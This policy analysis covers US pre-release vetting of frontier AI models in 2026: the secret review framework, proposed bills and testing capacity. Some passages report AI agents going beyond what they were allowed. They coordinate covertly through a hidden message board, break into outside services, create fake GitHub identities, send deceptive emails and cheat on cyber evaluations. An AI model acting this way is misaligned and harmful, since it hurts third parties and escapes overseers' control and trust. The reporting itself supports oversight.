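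A central list of unpatched flaws is also an attractive target for thieves. The NSA, which helps with the clearinghouse, is an intelligence agency and has uses for such flaws. The order has no specific rule on whether agencies may exploit the flaws companies report. A company that worries about this can stay out, but then the clearinghouse can't stop it from duplicating others' work.

Companies also need legal protection before they share such information. Protect Democracy, a non-profit that has sued for the scheme's documents, argued in a September court filing that Gold Eagle depended on statutory protections due to expire at the end of that month. Congress was debating those protections at the time (Protect Democracy, 2026). The group also asked for the terms on which AI companies take part in Gold Eagle. The government's list of relevant records contains nothing matching that description,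 so companies may not have received written terms, or the search may have missed them.

### What companies heard in August

On Monday 3 August, a White House official said that the review framework had been complete by its 1 August deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August, staff from selected companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, came to the White House to go through it. Officials told them that the text would not be published.

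The public knows the framework's contents only through people who attended or heard about the briefings. According to Axios, the framework defines a covered model as one that is closed, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. It doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". "National security risk" might include biological or other dangers, although the order itself provides only for a test of cyber ability.

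During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it. Various officials take part, as they did with Sol, and no single office runs the process.

Axios also reported that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the 30 days. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, takes this to mean the developer's own staff. That would be a big concession by developers, who use their new models internally for months before release. But the order calls for protection against insider risk when it describes the government's access, so the limit may apply to government employees instead. Nobody outside the process can tell which reading is right without the text.

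Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. Later training can change what a model does and how well its safeguards work, so an assessment of an early version might be out of date by launch. But a developer that learns of a serious weakness a month before launch has less time to fix it and more money at stake if it delays the release.

Little of this seems to have been new to the largest developers. Semafor reported before the meeting that people expected the framework to mirror evaluations already under way. In July, for example, Google had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before releasing it, Forlini reported.

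### The exemption for open models

*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported the exemption the day after the briefing. Axios' sources said the framework also cannot be read as restricting open models after their developers release them.

There are decent arguments for exempting open-weight models. The US government can't make a Chinese company submit its model, so a review would in practice burden only American open-weight models, which compete with Chinese models that anyone can download. Many open-weight developers are also smaller and less able to wait a month. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who favours open models, had met Trump and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick the week before, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*. No report shows that he asked for the exemption.

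From a security point of view, though, the exemption covers the models that need a check before release more than closed models do, because nobody can recall an open-weight model afterwards. The exemption matters little while American open-weight models are well behind in hacking, but it would matter a lot if one caught up.

It also leaves out the models that most worry American officials. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which reached the level of Mythos 5 in November, would be exempt even if Moonshot were willing to take part. U.S. officials can download and test such a model once it is public, but by then attackers can download it too.

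Not all open-weight developers welcome the exemption. Some told Nolan that customers might prefer closed models that appear to have government approval. Others weren't sure whether they could submit a model if they wanted to.

### The government's refusal to publish the text

CBS News reported that the White House had not released the framework by 10 September, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, found it still unreleased in mid-October. Conner also asked whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments, a question that matters to Britain's AI Security Institute.

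Protect Democracy had requested the documents on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, the law that lets anyone ask for federal records, and sued on 1 September. The group wanted to know what the scheme contained, which companies were participating and what legal authority was behind it, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). On 15 September it narrowed the request to four categories of document.

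On 30 October the government refused to release anything. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the index that came with the refusal, which lists 30 records with a total of 60 pages:

- The framework is a seven-page document dated 31 July.
- A seven-page draft of an executive order, dated 24 May, is the only record that the government cites on the scheme's legal authority.
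- The other 28 records, with 46 pages between them, tell AI developers which trusted partners officials have cleared to use a covered model before its release.

The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration refused despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy. By early November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's grounds for refusing. The framework's text remains unpublished.

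### Models released since September

The 28 messages to developers are the best evidence of how the process works. They date from 25 June, the day before Sol's limited launch, to 17 September, so officials were still clearing partners weeks after finishing the framework. The government said the names came from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted to the national cyber director's office. This matches OpenAI's account that it sent in names for Sol and got feedback.

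The index is awkward for the White House, which said in July that companies needed no permission to release their models. Officials could reply that clearing a partner is different from approving a release, and that developers submit their lists by choice. But if a developer won't give a partner a model until officials clear that partner, then for the partner, the clearance works as an approval.

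OpenAI began the phased release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*). A full 30-day review before that date would have had to start by 4 August, the day companies were first briefed on the framework. Officials may have needed less time, or started earlier under the summer's informal arrangements. Some of the clearances from this period may concern Astra, but the index does not name the developers or models.

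Other autumn releases also came in tiers. Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 for vetted partners, Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to vetted defenders first, and OpenAI limited GPT-6 Cyber to selected customers. But developers already used tiers before the order, so a staged launch doesn't prove that the NSA's director had declared a model covered or that officials had spent 30 days testing it. The last message in the index also predates OpenAI's November release by at least about six weeks.

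Independent checks have also become harder. In June, administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing reports on its model reviews while agencies implement the order, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. A developer may describe a government test in its own safety report, but readers then have only the developer's account.

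### The dispute over secrecy

In September, 28 organisations asked Trump to publish the framework. The letter, from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology, had an unusual mix of supporters, including the conservative Americans for Prosperity and the free-market R Street Institute as well as Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress. The groups accepted that officials might need to withhold some passages, but wanted to see the standards, requirements and operating procedures.

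The coalition's main economic argument was that sharing a rulebook with only the largest companies helps them stay ahead. Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, reported that officials had generally left smaller and open-source companies out of the discussions, but Forlini's sources said a variety of smaller companies were at the August meeting.

A small developer that hasn't read the framework could lose out to a large rival that has. Suppose the small developer expects to finish a strong coding model in March and needs to tell customers when they can have it. It has to guess whether to allow an extra month for the review, while the rival knows what officials will want, what security the review requires and how to propose partners. Semafor reported a related worry in the industry, that companies might stay out of the review because they don't know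 enough about it.

The harm today is probably limited, since Axios' sources expected many companies with less advanced systems to fall outside the framework, and any developer can ask the government whether its model is covered. But the companies closest to the threshold are the most likely to challenge the leaders, and they have the most to lose from not knowing the rules.

Critics also object to secrecy on principle. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" and wrote that the country can't have secret, voluntary rules for such an important technology. R Street's Adam Thierer expected something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than the Biden administration's approach. Representative Lori Trahan wanted a civilian agency in charge so that people could see and question its actions.

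The White House gave Semafor no reason for its decision in August. Its October letter relies on legal exemptions, some stronger than others, for national security, information shared under a 2015 cybersecurity law, confidential business information, and privileged advice within government.

There is good reason to keep the tests secret, because developers could otherwise game them. A detailed description of dangerous tasks might also help attackers. Keeping partners' names secret is reasonable too, since attackers might target the partners and a developer's customer list is valuable to its competitors.

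Neither reason applies to the ordinary rules, such as what a developer must submit, how officials store a model, or what makes a company eligible as a partner. Officials had already explained at least some of these rules to several competing companies. If they could do so without causing "grave damage to national security", they could probably publish a redacted version. The government says no part of the 60 pages can safely be separated from the rest, which is hard to believe of a whole framework for a voluntary programme.

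### A simpler voluntary scheme and two repairs

In May, before the order, Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier proposed a simpler plan. According to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, a developer would let CAISI test a model some weeks before launch if the model could do something substantially new. The government could use that time to identify threats and coordinate a response through existing channels.

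The plan needs no new law and gives officials no list of customers to approve, and CAISI was already testing models on a similar basis. The institute also argues that any regulatory choke point will eventually become a political tool for whichever administration inherits it. The events of June made that argument more persuasive.

But the plan depends on developers' goodwill. They would have to admit that a model was materially more capable, hand it over on time and act on any problems the review found, even when a competitor was about to launch. The largest developers have mostly cooperated so far. It is less clear what a company short of money would do if officials found a problem that would take three months to fix.

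The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes keeping the order and fixing two parts of it. In October, its author, Mingyan Liu, objected that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. Liu wants the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research centres as assessors. Candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which already do classified work and don't depend on AI developers for money.

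Federal agencies would still make the final decision. Liu compares this to FedRAMP, the programme through which the US government checks the security of cloud services. Adding an assessor would take time, but she considers the delay manageable because the centres already have contracts, secure buildings and technical staff.

The centres would be independent of the developers but less independent of the government. The Defense Department, which sponsors them and oversees the NSA, has been in a bitter dispute with Anthropic. The centres could still catch technical errors, such as a test that a model failed only because of a software fault, but they would offer weaker protection against a political decision.

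Liu also proposes that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does, such as maintaining software used by many hospitals or running part of the electricity grid. This could be the more useful of the two changes. It would cost little, reveal nothing about the classified tests and let a rejected company see what it lacked. Officials could still exclude an applicant on the basis of secret intelligence.

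### Harm before the review begins

The government's 30-day review depends on a planned release, so a model used only inside the company never has to reach that stage. Such a model can still write code, run experiments and operate on the company's networks, often with fewer safeguards than a customer version would have. The order allows earlier contact, since developers can ask about models still under development, but the reported preference for near-final versions suggests that contact will come later.

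The July break-in at Hugging Face by AI agents OpenAI was testing shows the problem. According to Nolan, OpenAI researchers traced it to early May, when agents in tests of an unreleased model began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. The notes grew into a message board where the agents shared partial exploits and divided up work.

A review shortly before launch could not have prevented this, because the harm came from testing the model. Anthropic also disclosed three similar incidents. Meta reported that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had mistakenly been given internet access during a test conducted by the security company Irregular, and had then broken into another company's service and made unauthorised changes. Irregular blamed a badly configured test environment and stressed that the model had not escaped from a sealed one.

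Government testers face the same danger. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its cyber tests, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. The models created fake identities on the code-sharing site GitHub and sent deceptive emails. The institute had deliberately given them internet access and turned off important safeguards. It is now building tighter network controls and real-time monitoring.

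An American review could run into the same trouble if it reduces a model's safeguards to see what the model can do. The framework's secure storage and access logs should help against theft and misuse by staff. To contain the model itself, testers also need to control which networks it can reach and monitor what it does there.

The AI Now Institute criticises the framework for missing dangerous capabilities that companies are still building or testing. Some developers now publish information about this stage themselves. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on the model's internal deployment and reports tests for unintended communication between agents. This information is useful, but OpenAI published it on the day the phased release began, after the internal use it describes.

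The review could start earlier, when a developer first gives a model broad access to the developer's own systems. Officials would then see more unfinished models, many of which would never reach the public, and developers would have to reveal more of their research. A less burdensome option is to require developers to report serious incidents during testing promptly. The government would then have learned about the agents' message board if OpenAI had noticed it in May. Under a voluntary framework, the developer decides whether to do either.

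## Proposals for mandatory vetting, and the laws behind them

The review under Executive Order 14409 is voluntary, and Congress has passed no law defining when the government may block an AI model. In 2026 a think tank, two developers and several members of Congress proposed binding rules. The proposals differ most on who could stop a release and what they would have to prove first.

### What European and state laws require

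The EU AI Act and the laws of California and New York require safety plans and disclosure, but none of them makes a developer wait for approval before releasing a model. The EU act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can also require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model after its release. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, describe the risks of each new frontier model when they release it, and report critical safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar.

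These duties overlap enough that one document can serve several of them. OpenAI's framework covers both EU and Californian law, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, and the company will consider at least every six months whether to update its EU reports on its most capable models. METR (2025), a group that evaluates AI models, has published a template for such a framework, based mainly on the EU's code of practice and partly on SB 53. METR does not believe the template reduces risks to acceptable levels.

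The state laws passed partly because they required little that was new. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on the grounds that it would formalise what many frontier developers already did, with fines for those that broke their own commitments. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills with foreign rules, finds that the more demanding state bills failed.

### Five proposals for federal rules

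*Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the centre-left think tank Third Way, calls for every frontier model to be assessed before launch on the question "Is this model safe to release?" A model that fails would stay off the market. Defenders of critical infrastructure would get access before the public.

By autumn, the main bill in Congress was the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan had introduced it in July. It would require the largest developers to hire licensed private auditors and let the commerce secretary stop a model in an emergency. Trahan has since revised the bill, but the comparison below uses the July version.

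Anthropic's rival draft became public when Politico obtained it in October. Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft also relies on private evaluators but would require the government to go to court to block a model. After safety advocates criticized the draft, Anthropic said it would revise the part that overrides state laws.

OpenAI's June blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), would make CAISI testing mandatory but let the developer decide whether to launch. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned paper that circulated in November, would instead put federal examiners inside the companies. It borrows from the rules for nuclear sites and biological laboratories, which require stricter safeguards at higher hazard levels.

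| Question | Sexton, for Third Way | FRONTIER Act, July text | Anthropic's draft | OpenAI's blueprint | Unsigned framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which models? | Above a threshold of training size and capability | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Frontier models | The most capable models | The most advanced models, graded by hazard |
| Who tests? | CAISI or licensed private auditors | Licensed private auditors, for the largest developers | Private evaluators that register with the Commerce Department | CAISI | Federal examiners inside the company |
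| Do vetted defenders get the model first? | Yes, for critical infrastructure | Left to the developer | Left to the developer | Left to the developer | Left to the developer |
| Who can block a release? | CAISI or a licensed auditor | The commerce secretary | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks | Nobody | Not specified |
| On what proof? | A failed safety review | A written finding of imminent catastrophic risk | Imminent risk of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Not applicable | Not specified |
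| For how long, and with what appeal? | Temporary where possible, with no appeal route set out | 45 days, then 90 at a time, with a hearing and court review | A judge rules before any block | Not applicable | Not specified |

The FRONTIER Act neither requires nor forbids early access for defenders, but its definitions would affect programmes like Glasswing. Sharing a model mainly to develop or evaluate it does not count as deployment. A company that uses the model to search its own software is not evaluating the model, so giving that company access probably would count as deployment. The developer would then have to publish a report on the model's capabilities and risks by the time the first defenders received the model, though it could redact sensitive parts.

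The bill would require an auditor to judge safety measures only at "very large" developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. A developer that had raised and spent $15 billion but had almost no revenue would not count as "large", which requires $50 million in revenue. It would be subject to the emergency power and some reporting duties but would not need an audit. Officials could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, so if developers learn to train an equally dangerous model with less computing power, the bill might not cover it.

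Both bills let developers pay their auditors. To get a licence under the FRONTIER Act, an auditor must show the government that it is independent of the industry and has an adequate method. It can lose the licence if models it verified turn out to be unsafe, unless it flagged the problem and the developer ignored it. Fathom, a group that promotes private verification, argues that competing auditors can improve their methods faster than a legislature can rewrite a rule. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators also compete, but they certify themselves instead of getting a licence. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expects them to compete to offer the cheapest and "least bothersome" audits, which seems likely when the company under review is also the customer.

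### How much proof a block would need

The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft use similar harm thresholds: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. Under the FRONTIER Act, the damage has to come from a single incident, and a fall in share prices doesn't count.

The FRONTIER Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", which is a less demanding standard than "imminent" suggests. The risk has to exist now or soon, but the attack itself could be a year away. On that reading, a model that already gives criminals dangerous help could qualify on the day of its release, even if nobody was planning an attack.

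The risk must also be "foreseeable and material", but the bill sets no numerical threshold for either word. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of contributing to a $5 billion cyberattack over the next three months, which makes the expected damage $100 million. If keeping the model off the market for those months would cost its users $40 million, blocking it is worthwhile even though the attack is unlikely. An official who considers a 2% chance material would block the model, but one who sets the threshold at 10% would allow it.

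The bill's auditors would instead judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking probability and size into account. A model worth $1 billion to its users over the same period would pass easily. The secretary's emergency power doesn't require this weighing, so he could lawfully stop a model that the auditors had approved.

Anthropic's draft bill would have a judge decide whether the Commerce Department can block a model. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) explains that an evaluator who finds an imminent risk has 72 hours to tell the department. The department must then make its own detailed case, and the court decides every question "without deference" to the evaluator or the department. The judge must consider the harm that a block would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin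 of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, objects that the draft doesn't tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

The FRONTIER Act also bears on Anthropic's main defence of Fable 5, that other models could do the same things. The Act excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible elsewhere, but only if the source is "other than a foundation model", so a developer couldn't use that exclusion by pointing to GPT-5.5 or a Chinese open-weight model. The developer would have to rely on another clause, which covers only help with weapons "that is not publicly available", and argue that anyone can download the same help.

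### One model under each proposal

Suppose a developer with $20 billion in revenue finishes a model that can write working exploits for most web browsers. Outside experts spend 2,000 hours attacking its safeguards and find no universal jailbreak, but about one dangerous request in 500 gets through.

Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI would test the model together with its safeguards and might recommend a stricter filter. The developer could launch without the stricter filter, as long as it published the findings and its response. If CAISI missed its deadline, for example because it lacked staff, the developer could launch without the results.

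The unsigned framework would probably put the model at a high hazard level because of its hacking ability. Examiners would already have been on site during training, with full access to check whether the safeguards suited that level. If they thought one failure in 500 was too many, it isn't clear that they could do more than press the developer to improve.

Sexton's plan would require a reviewer to approve or reject the model. Power companies and hospitals would get it first, which would give them time to fix flaws before attackers get even occasional help from it. But his memo doesn't define "safe", so one reviewer might approve the model because of its safeguards and another might reject it because of what it could do without them.

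Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer could launch on the day it chose. Sexton mainly criticizes the bill for never requiring anyone to decide before release whether a model should be blocked. The auditor would judge the developer's safety measures as part of its continuing work and alert the secretary only if it saw an imminent catastrophic risk, which it probably wouldn't see given these test results.

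Anthropic's draft would lead to the same launch. But if someone found a universal jailbreak a week later, the commerce secretary could quickly issue a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act, without notice if the danger was too urgent. Under Anthropic's draft, the department would have to persuade a judge while the model stayed online, unless the developer withdrew it. OpenAI's blueprint gives CAISI no power to intervene.

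Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary may "restrict" a model as well as suspend it, so an order could stop public access and let vetted defenders keep using the model. That would be a sensible response to the jailbreak. But if officials listed the permitted users in the order, they would bring back customer-by-customer approval, this time with a legal basis.

### Objections to a power to block

Delay is the most practical objection. Developers release new models every few months, and Sexton accepts that government agencies can take years to act. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft avoid most of this delay because they let a model launch unless someone intervenes. If every launch needs approval, a deadline would help, and early access could run during the review. A water company with early access could then make repairs while officials spent a month reviewing the public release.

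Political misuse is a more serious danger. The FRONTIER Act gives its emergency power to the secretary of the department that stopped Fable 5, and he would also appoint the official who licenses the auditors. The act's safeguards, listed in a *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, go well beyond those that came with the June letter to Anthropic. Each order must state its basis and the conditions for lifting it, and Congress receives a copy. The developer can ask for a fast hearing, at which the secretary must justify the order, and can then go to federal court in Washington.

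But a provisional order needs only a preliminary determination and can last 45 days. A hostile administration could therefore keep a model off the market for that long without a final written finding, unless a hearing or a court ended the order sooner. By comparison, Fable 5 was offline for 18 days in June. Shortening the limit to two weeks would reduce the damage from a bad order and still leave time to deal with most jailbreaks.

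The bill would also make its emergency power the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That should prevent another export-control letter like the one in June, but only if officials admit that such a risk is their reason. The June letter cited foreign military intelligence, and a future secretary could cite the same grounds.

A third worry is that vetting protects large firms, which can afford lawyers and auditors. The suspicion is reasonable, since two of the five proposals come from market leaders. The FRONTIER Act addresses it by reserving its most expensive duties for the largest developers, but this leaves the gap for rich companies without revenue. Companies also complain about different rules in each state. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls such a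 patchwork costly and self-defeating and argues for one federal law that overrides state laws.

The most serious legal challenge to mandatory vetting may be on free-speech grounds. American judges are especially suspicious of rules that require permission before publication. It isn't settled whether the protection courts have given published code extends to a model or to access to one. If it does, the vetting procedure will matter a great deal. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a film-licensing law partly because the censor did not have to go to court quickly and prove its case there. Of the proposals, Anthropic's draft fits that precedent best. The FRONTIER Act puts the burden of proof on the government but leaves it to the developer to sue, and a licence for every release would be the hardest to defend.

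### Objections to having no such power

Under OpenAI's blueprint, a developer could receive a report that its model was dangerous, publish the report and launch the model the same day. Publicity would deter a company that depends on banks and hospitals for its income, but it might not deter one that was running out of money or about to lose its lead. If that company released a dangerous open-weight model, it could not take the model back.

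OpenAI responds that CAISI first needs expertise and credibility, and should take on new duties gradually. The blueprint would still penalise developers for breaking the disclosure and safety rules, and they would remain liable for severe harm. Federal agencies could use a frontier model only if it had gone through a recognised evaluation, which would also affect foreign developers that want government customers.

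The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organisations told Senate leaders in September that this kind of transparency isn't enough. They want the government to set binding safety standards and independent auditors to check compliance. They also want federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, the opposite of what Londono wants.

The best argument for giving CAISI the power to block models is that officials will block them anyway. They stopped Fable 5 with export controls and limited GPT-5.6 Sol with a request that OpenAI felt unable to refuse. Sexton writes that a standing government veto "is already the status quo". If Congress gives CAISI no power to block and leaves the Commerce Department's other powers alone, the next dispute could go much like the one in June.

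This also weakens the case for Anthropic's draft as a safety measure. Hashim thinks the draft could make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now, partly because it would prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on catastrophic-risk grounds. He attributes this to the company's experience with a "capricious executive branch". Anthropic's fear is understandable after June, but having a judge hear both sides within days would address most of it. The draft could let the department block a model in the meantime.

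A power over releases would still miss models that developers use only internally. In *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, a Brennan Center brief, Toh (2026) argues that safeguards must also cover risky uses out of public view. On paper, the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders can cover development and internal use. The unsigned framework's examiners would be more likely to notice a problem like the OpenAI agents' message board, because they would be present when it started.

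A block also works only if the developer can carry it out. In July, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill that would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical means to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026).

### The bills of December 2026

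According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Congress had three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI by early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, though the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have, and the Anthropic and OpenAI proposals would.

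Of the three proposals, only Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act requires full case-by-case approval. The developer of the imagined browser-hacking model could not launch it until the government agreed, however good its safeguards were. The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and has no binding federal safety standards.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, resembles the unsigned framework but gives the government more power. Federal evaluators would work inside the companies and test models even before internal use. Models would have to meet government standards, and the commerce secretary could block those that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI could also limit how fast a developer increases its models' capabilities. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three.

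Maloy is the only Republican who formally supports any of these bills, although Trahan is still talking to Obernolte about the revised FRONTIER Act. A licensing law would also need the signature of a president whose executive order ruled out licensing, or enough votes to override his veto.

Even if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in January 2027, most of it would not take effect until mid-2028, but the secretary's emergency power would start almost at once. For about a year and a half, the government could stop a model without yet having the standards or inspectors to judge it.

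## The staff and time needed to approve every release

A government that wants to approve every release needs people who can test frontier models, and enough of them to keep up with developers. The United States has a small testing office and Britain has a larger one, but neither was set up to license models.

### What CAISI and the British institute have

Britain's AI Security Institute says it gets £66 million a year and has more than 100 technical staff, besides its policy and operations teams. It also has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion.

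CAISI, now renamed CAISSI, gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, ABC News reported in November. In July, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* said the British institute received almost six times as much as CAISI. The ratios differ because a $10 million federal loan, spread over fiscal 2025 and 2026, raised CAISI's funding to about $15 million a year. Fiscal 2026 ended in September, so the $10 million figure is probably the better guide now.

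CAISI's headcount is less certain. The Next Web put it at just under 200 in May, but Transformer says the British institute has more than three times CAISI's staff, which suggests a few dozen people. CAISI's $10 million budget also suggests the lower number. IFP, a Washington think tank, estimates that one technical employee costs the government about $350,000 a year with overheads, so 28 employees would use up the whole budget.

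Members of both parties support giving CAISI more money, but they haven't agreed on how much. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House hearing that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources", FedScoop (2026) reported. The White House's request for $27 million for fiscal 2027 was written before Mythos Preview came out. A House bill would authorise $20 million a year. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that insufficient and proposed an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it and conceded that the right amount isn't yet knowable.

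IFP estimates that a limited CAISI would cost $26 million a year and a fully equipped one $84 million. Both estimates cover the jobs in the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan, such as building tests and monitoring foreign models, but not approving releases.

The office has also had trouble keeping its leaders. In April the White House removed a new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days, and his successor resigned within months. In October the administration planned to move three senior officials to the White House, and an official there attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Some people think the move could bring the office more prominence and money, while critics fear that politics will influence its findings.

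CAISI's record is respectable for its size. It had completed 40 evaluations by May 2026, about two a month since its first agreements with developers. Transformer notes that OpenAI's and Anthropic's published reports on GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. This is only weak evidence that CAISI's testing is worse, because developers choose what to list and some of CAISI's findings may be classified.

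A government can build a team like this fairly quickly if it pays for one. Britain's AISI had just over 30 technical researchers in May 2024, according to its progress reports, so the team roughly tripled in two years.

### What one evaluation takes

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI says at least 20 business days is appropriate for most serious risks. The 30-day review in Executive Order 14409 contains about 21 business days, just above that minimum.

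Testers usually get less time. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects the testing periods that developers and testers have disclosed. miclchen used an AI model for the research and spot-checked the results. The British institute had eight days with Claude Opus 4.5 and three working days with Opus 4.6, while CAISI had a week with each. Apollo Research, another evaluator, decided not to give a formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because the experiments would have taken too long to develop. METR worked on GPT-5 for three weeks.

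*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (Axios, 2026) reports that some testers say they now get days with a model where they used to get weeks. Many also share one connection to the model with other testers and soon hit its usage limit. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, traces both problems to the fact that developers give access voluntarily, so testers "have to stay on their good side". A legal duty to submit models could set a minimum for testing time and access, which is an argument for mandatory review even if officials never block a release.

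Reviewers also need more than time with the public version. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final model, a "railfree" version, the model's unedited reasoning, a setup guide and written answers about OpenAI's safety claims. OpenAI's communications and legal teams then had to approve the post before METR published it.

Computing power matters more in testing than it used to, because models can now work on a problem for hours, and a dangerous model can pass a test that gives it too little. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measured how results change with the number of tokens a model may use. Models solved about 8% of the institute's short hacking tasks only after using 10 million tokens or more, and none finished its longer test, The Last Ones, with a budget below 30 million. When the institute raised the limit from 2.5 million tokens per task to 50 million,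 the best models went from reliably completing tasks that take a human roughly two hours to completing ones that take 14.

A model can use billions of tokens on a task that would take a person a week. At the prices Anthropic set for Glasswing members, Mythos Preview cost $25,000 per billion input tokens and $125,000 per billion output tokens. Testers also need to run each task several times. A developer can waive the charges, but it still has to provide the computing power.

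The tests also become less useful as models improve. Experts took five months to build Zero Energy, the British institute's hardest simulated network, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts, the fastest of which took a little over five hours and cost about $50. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. The test was useful for revealing a large jump between the two generations, but it can't show how much better the next model is.

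This is a problem for IFP's budget, which assumes that tests last for many years and that the engineers who build them can later move to running them. CAISI would probably have to keep building new tests, at least for cyber.

Harder tests may also need unpublished software flaws, since a model could look up published ones. Chris Canal of the testing company EquiStamp told Axios that one such flaw costs $50,000 to $100,000, and that he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Twenty would cost $1 million to $2 million, or 10% to 20% of CAISI's annual allocation. The buyer would also have to leave the flaws unreported to keep the test useful, so users would stay exposed.

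Staff also have to review the results. In July the British institute reported cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, so a raw score may be too high or too low, and someone has to work out what the model did before relying on it.

Finally, testing can go wrong, as it did in July when models attacked real people and organisations. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the British institute was running 122 attempts with seven models. Its security team noticed odd network traffic on 28 July, and within an hour the institute had ended all the runs. It also stopped related evaluations and cut off its own staff's access to the most capable models. If this happened on day 20 of a 30-day review, officials would have to decide before testing was finished or ask the developer for more time.

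### How many models officials would hold at once

The number of models under review at any moment equals the number released per day multiplied by the number of days each review takes. Google DeepMind released four models in seven weeks in autumn 2026, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis. That is 4/49, or about 0.08 models a day. If each needed a 30-day review, officials would be reviewing about 2.4 Google models at a time.

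The table varies the assumptions. It covers the five developers with CAISI agreements and, for a busy case, assumes they all release as fast as Google did. CAISI doesn't publish how many people an evaluation takes, so the figure of eight full-time testers per model is an illustration.

| Releases that need a review | Length of review | Models under review at once | Testers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
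| All of Google's | 7 days | 0.6 | 5 |
| All of Google's | 30 days | 2.4 | 20 |
| All of Google's | 90 days | 7.3 | 59 |
| One in four of Google's | 30 days | 0.6 | 5 |
| All from five developers | 30 days | 12.2 | 98 |
| One in four from five developers | 30 days | 3.1 | 24 |

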